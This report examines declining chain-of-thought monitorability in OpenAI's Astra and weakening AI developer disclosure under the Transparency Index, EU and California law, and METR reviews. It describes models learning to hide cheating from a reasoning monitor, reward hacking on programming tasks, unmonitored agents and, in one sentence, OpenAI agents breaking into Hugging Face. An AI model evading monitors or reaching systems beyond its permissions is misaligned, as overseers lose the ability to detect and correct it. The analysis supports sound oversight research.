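OpenAI researchers attributed Astra's drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in the model's design or direct training pressure on the text. A developer can reverse a design choice, but if the researchers are right, each more capable generation will be harder to monitor unless somebody finds a remedy.

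*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to be explained by capability alone. It gives 5 to 9 minutes as the expected score on AISI's test for a model of Astra's general ability. Astra also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets it do more computation without writing more. OpenAI believes the recurrence had little effect.

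Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave the critics some support. Models that were better at predicting the next token after their first stage of training could solve more problems without written reasoning, but so could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI called both this control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. Capability is therefore the best-supported cause but not the only one, and the study does not show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra.

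Forecasts in this area have already been too optimistic. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report that drew on 25 expert interviews, expected oversight to weaken without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. *Astra is hard to monitor* forecasts that if capability gains are the only cause of the decline, monitoring of written reasoning is unlikely to last another year unless developers actively improve it.

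That is probably too pessimistic for long, difficult tasks, where the model still has to write out its reasoning in readable form. For short decisions, it may already be too late. A company planning for 2028 should expect written reasoning to help it investigate why a week-long project went wrong, but not rely on it to learn why a model rejected one application.

### Training pressure on the text

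In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains why the company made written reasoning its main means of monitoring. If training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its written reasoning. But if a grader penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can improve its score either by cheating less or by mentioning it less.

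OpenAI has tried not to grade its models' reasoning since its first reasoning model, but Pachocki says the boundary between reasoning and other output is becoming less clear. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. A developer can also grade the reasoning by accident. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's did.

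Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the damage and tried to repair it. They trained a small open-weight model under direct pressure from a monitor until the monitor caught only 1.4 percent of its cheating on programming tasks. Their repair rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. The model writes several reasoning texts for the same prompt, and each one earns:

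reward = [ln(probability of the output given its own reasoning) − ln(average probability given all the texts)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose the output is the single token "B". Its probability is 0.8 after the reasoning written before it and 0.2 after each of three other texts. The average across all four is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If "B" were equally likely after all four texts, a reader would learn nothing about the output from the reasoning, and the reward would be zero.

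A model could earn this reward by writing in a private code, so the method also penalises the model if a given text starts to lead to different outputs. Training involves no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. After training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding the model for writing more brought the catch rate to only 3.9 percent, so length does not explain the improvement.

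The result is promising, but the monitor still missed over 60 percent of the cheating, and the model was tiny by current standards. Developers would need to know whether the method works on a frontier model that can solve many of its tasks without writing out its reasoning.

### Shorter reasoning to save money

Written reasoning costs as much per token as the answer, so developers have good reason to shorten it. Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, to reason more briefly. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each text from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the steps needed to reach the answer) and legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings, so a text rated 4 for coverage but 1 for legibility scores only 2.

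| Test | Score before shortening | Score after | Loss recovered by the repair (percent) | Token savings kept (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3 | 80.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4 | 82.2 |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6 | 72.5 |

The losses were modest, and some of them could be recovered cheaply. For example, suppose a model priced like Astra, at $50 per million output tokens, cuts its reasoning from 10,000 tokens to 5,000, which lowers the cost of the reasoning from 50 cents to 25. A repair that keeps 80 percent of the savings would bring the cost to 30 cents. The extra 5 cents buys a more complete record, which is well worth the price for a buyer who needs to check the work but not for one who never reads the reasoning.

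The scores are seriously limited because Luna judged whether the text contained enough steps to reach the answer, not whether the model used those steps. Anwar and colleagues report that the improvements accompany better faithfulness, so the scores provide some evidence, but a high score alone would not show that the text determined the answer.

### Reasoning without words

Recurrent depth adds some unwritten computation to a model that still reasons in text. Latent reasoning, a more radical design, would feed a model's activations (its internal numbers) back into it instead of having it write words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists this as one way people could lose readable reasoning altogether. Latent reasoning is attractive because a word carries much less information than the thousands of activations behind it, so a model that didn't have to put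 each step into words might reason faster or better.

People would then have to rely on probes, attribution graphs and similar tools, which give a far less complete account than reasoning written in English. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read activations directly. These monitors could compensate for a gradual loss of information from the text, but they would be a poor substitute if the text disappeared before the tools improved.

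### Reasoning that customers cannot see

A developer may be able to read reasoning that its customers cannot. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from supervision. If customers could see it, the company would probably feel obliged to make it polite and presentable, which would mean grading it. A lesser reason was to stop competitors from distilling the model.

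The first reason is a good one, but it preserves transparency for the developer by reducing it for outsiders. A summary can also lose information. If the full reasoning mentions a decisive hint 40 percent of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the customer sees the hint in only 20 percent of cases. An outside researcher who tested the summaries could not tell whether a missing hint was absent from the full reasoning or dropped from the summary. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving auditors the full text under an agreement never to use it in training.

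### The 2025 joint statement

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement on preserving readable reasoning. The group included Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, AISI and several other organisations. They called monitoring this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, but acknowledged that it would miss some misbehaviour and recommended using it alongside other methods. They also asked frontier developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect how well reasoning can be monitored.

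Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the statement also recommended that developers evaluate monitorability and report the results. OpenAI did so for Astra and published the unfavorable results prominently. It still released the model, which the statement did not advise against. The statement set no minimum level of monitorability, so a developer can follow it, conclude that a new design will make reasoning harder to read, and adopt the design anyway because it makes the model more capable.

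Pachocki now wants binding safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors or governments could enforce. AISI's mathematics test shows that at least one relevant quantity can be measured before release. But limiting it would restrict an ability that customers value, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning is faster and cheaper to use. A company that accepted such a limit alone would give its competitors an advantage, so the limit is much more likely to last if it applies to every company.

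## Audits of disclosure: what developers tell the public

OpenAI has chosen to hide its models' written reasoning from customers but to publish Astra's poor monitorability results. Other developers make different choices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published three times since 2023, is the best measure of what developers disclose. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, and most of those in the index are language models.

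### One hundred questions

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) drew up 100 indicators for the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, each describing something a company could disclose. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. To satisfy one of these, for example, a company must disclose the five largest sources of each kind of training data. The other 66 cover the model itself, tests of its risks, how people use it, and the effects of that use.

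The team asked each of 23 companies for a report on its main model, and seven sent one. It compiled reports on six others from public documents and used an AI agent to look for missing information. The team then discussed the findings with the companies.

Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for describing how it rewards people who find faults as for revealing how much computing power it used for training. The researchers do not check whether the disclosures are true.

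The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is out of 100, was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

Companies revealed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether some cheap models match expensive ones only because they were trained on the test questions.

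A developer that publishes a model's parameters may disclose little else. Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### How much did disclosure really fall?

The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the change, because the 2024 and 2025 editions cover different companies. Nine companies appear in both.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
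|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | −6 |

These nine account for only about six points of the fall. Another eight or nine come from adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored poorly. The rest comes from the departure of five companies that had done better than average in 2024.

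Even the six-point fall may not mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers added indicators for 2025 and made several old ones harder to satisfy. Nobody has scored the 2025 disclosures by the 2024 rules, so we don't know how much of the fall comes from the harder questions. They cannot be the whole explanation, though, since IBM gained 31 points and Mistral lost 37 on the same questions.

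Scores also depend on whether a company takes part. In 2024, companies that prepared reports for the index disclosed previously unpublished facts for an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the 21-point rise from 2023. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then dropped from 74 to 30 percent. Mistral and Anthropic were among those that stopped, so part of Mistral's fall may come from not submitting a report. Meta did submit one and still lost 29 points. It had also released no technical report for Llama 4, so it is the clearest case of a large developer becoming more secretive.

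Comparing the same companies' ranks avoids most of the problems caused by changes in the questions between editions. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Another approach is to track specific disclosures over time. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, despite having the third-highest score.

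The index's website lists no 2026 edition. The latest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced several times. Three averages, each based on data collected in a different way, are too few to extrapolate to 2028, and all three predate European regulators' power to fine developers.

### Why companies keep quiet

Developers withhold information mainly because of competition. A rival that learns which training methods worked can skip the experiments that failed. This harms only the developer, while customers, researchers and the public share the benefits of disclosure, so a company that considers only its own interests will publish too little.

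The risk of lawsuits discourages developers from disclosing their training data. A developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors. IBM is the only company in the index that both describes its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and lets outside parties such as auditors see it. Its customers are businesses, which may worry about being sued. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. Buyers may therefore be able to get more disclosure by insisting on it, although these companies may just have less to hide.

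Security is a good reason to withhold some facts, such as a way around a model's safeguards or a method for giving it dangerous abilities, but a poor reason to withhold figures on water use. Energy figures are a less clear case, because a competitor could use them to estimate how much computing went into training.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Article 53 requires them to:

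- keep technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can demand
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Only the summary has to be public. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not individual works. An author could therefore learn that a developer had copied a site, but not whether it had copied a particular book. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

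Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that. These duties may give a regulator far more information than the public gets, and an index based on public documents would miss it.

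The European Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion if its sales continued for a year at their third-quarter rate.

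The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, says the Office's earlier approach was very cooperative and the requests were less simple than their title suggested. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

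The EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement of the AI Act began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in August.

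### What California requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and states how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

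SB 53 does not require a developer to reveal its training data, the size of its model or the electricity it used. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. A fine that small will not change the behaviour of a company that thinks secrecy is worth billions, although the company could also lose customers or face other lawsuits over false statements.

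SB 53 may not last until 2028 in its present form. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied to critics that Anthropic had played a key role in passing SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. A company can consistently support a state law and later propose a federal replacement. Whether the public would learn more or less depends on what the replacement requires developers to disclose.

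### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers also publish documents that argue for their models' safety. A system card describes how a developer tested a particular model, usually at its release. A risk report covers a company's models together and makes a case for how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has long sections on misaligned models and on AI that automates research. It also contains admissions that could embarrass the company. The contents list in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* includes training that exposed written reasoning to grading pressure, and agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

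Readers of such a report have to trust the company's choice of evidence, though METR's reviews offer some check on it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 15. The reviewers read only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but suggested only minor changes.

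Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Limited capability will provide less reassurance as models become more capable.

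The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

An earlier review, published by METR (2026) in May, found an outright error in Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey on the use of the model within the company, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had emerged since February. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

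In November METR published two reviews based on much wider access. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The wider access did not lead to a fuller public account, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe roughly what they covered.

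The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research, a figure close to the limit of 2 times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2 times and added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No survey or productivity estimate is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

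In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot do what a bank regulator does. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

The social ties are a reason for caution, but METR's reviews were critical enough to show that it is willing to contradict the company. The lack of authority is a stronger objection. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The offer is generous, but the company could withdraw it after a bad review or if competition increased. A regulator with a legal right of access would not need the company's permission.

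### Models that stay inside the company

The transparency index scores each company's flagship model, which in practice means one that customers can use. In July, Anthropic's most capable model was unavailable to customers. The company's August risk report calls it Model 2 and rates it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic chose to include it in the report, but another developer might not have disclosed a similar model.

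A developer can gain a lot from a model it never sells by using it to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Customers, outside researchers and journalists often find faults that the developer missed, but they cannot examine a model that is only used internally. Internal agents may also have access to the company's servers and training systems, where a serious fault could do more damage than in a chatbot.

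The laws only partly cover unreleased models. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. The developer's published framework must still cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and it must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But the public does not see these summaries, and developers can largely decide how strict their frameworks are. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

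METR has shown that outsiders can examine internal models at several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR said that, with a few exceptions noted in the report, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

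Unreleased models also make other forecasts less reliable. Suppose a developer used to release each model two months after finishing it but now waits eight months. Progress measured by release dates would seem to slow down even if the work inside the company had not. A forecaster who relies on public prices and time horizons would be further behind the real frontier and could not tell by how much.

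### Law or competition?

If disclosure depended only on competition, it would most likely decline by 2028. Compute, data and training methods become more valuable secrets as the market grows, and the fall in participation between 2024 and 2025 suggests that embarrassment over a low score is a weak incentive. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid the bottom but see little to gain from reaching the top.

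Law gives developers a stronger incentive to disclose, but only the facts it covers. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than the others in 2025, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. The scores predate enforcement, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so this is only weak evidence that the law increases disclosure. It is no evidence that the law will make developers disclose more about training data or compute.

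Governments may also weaken or delay laws they have passed. The EU has already delayed its rules for standalone high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. A federal law could still override California's.

By the end of 2028, the public will probably know more than it does now about how developers test released models, what risks they find and, in broad terms, where the training data came from. It will probably know no more about model size, training methods or the computing power used, because neither law requires developers to publish these details and doing so would help competitors. The outlook for unreleased models is worse, unless a legislature extends public reporting to internal use or more companies accept evaluators they cannot dismiss.

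The next edition of the index could test this forecast by also scoring the same companies under the 2025 rules. If the forecast is right, points for risk assessments and data sources should rise, while points for compute and model size should stay low. A rise in both groups would suggest that customers or public opinion were influencing disclosure more than the law was. If neither rose, the most likely explanations would be that developers had met their legal duties with very vague documents or that regulators had not enforced those duties.
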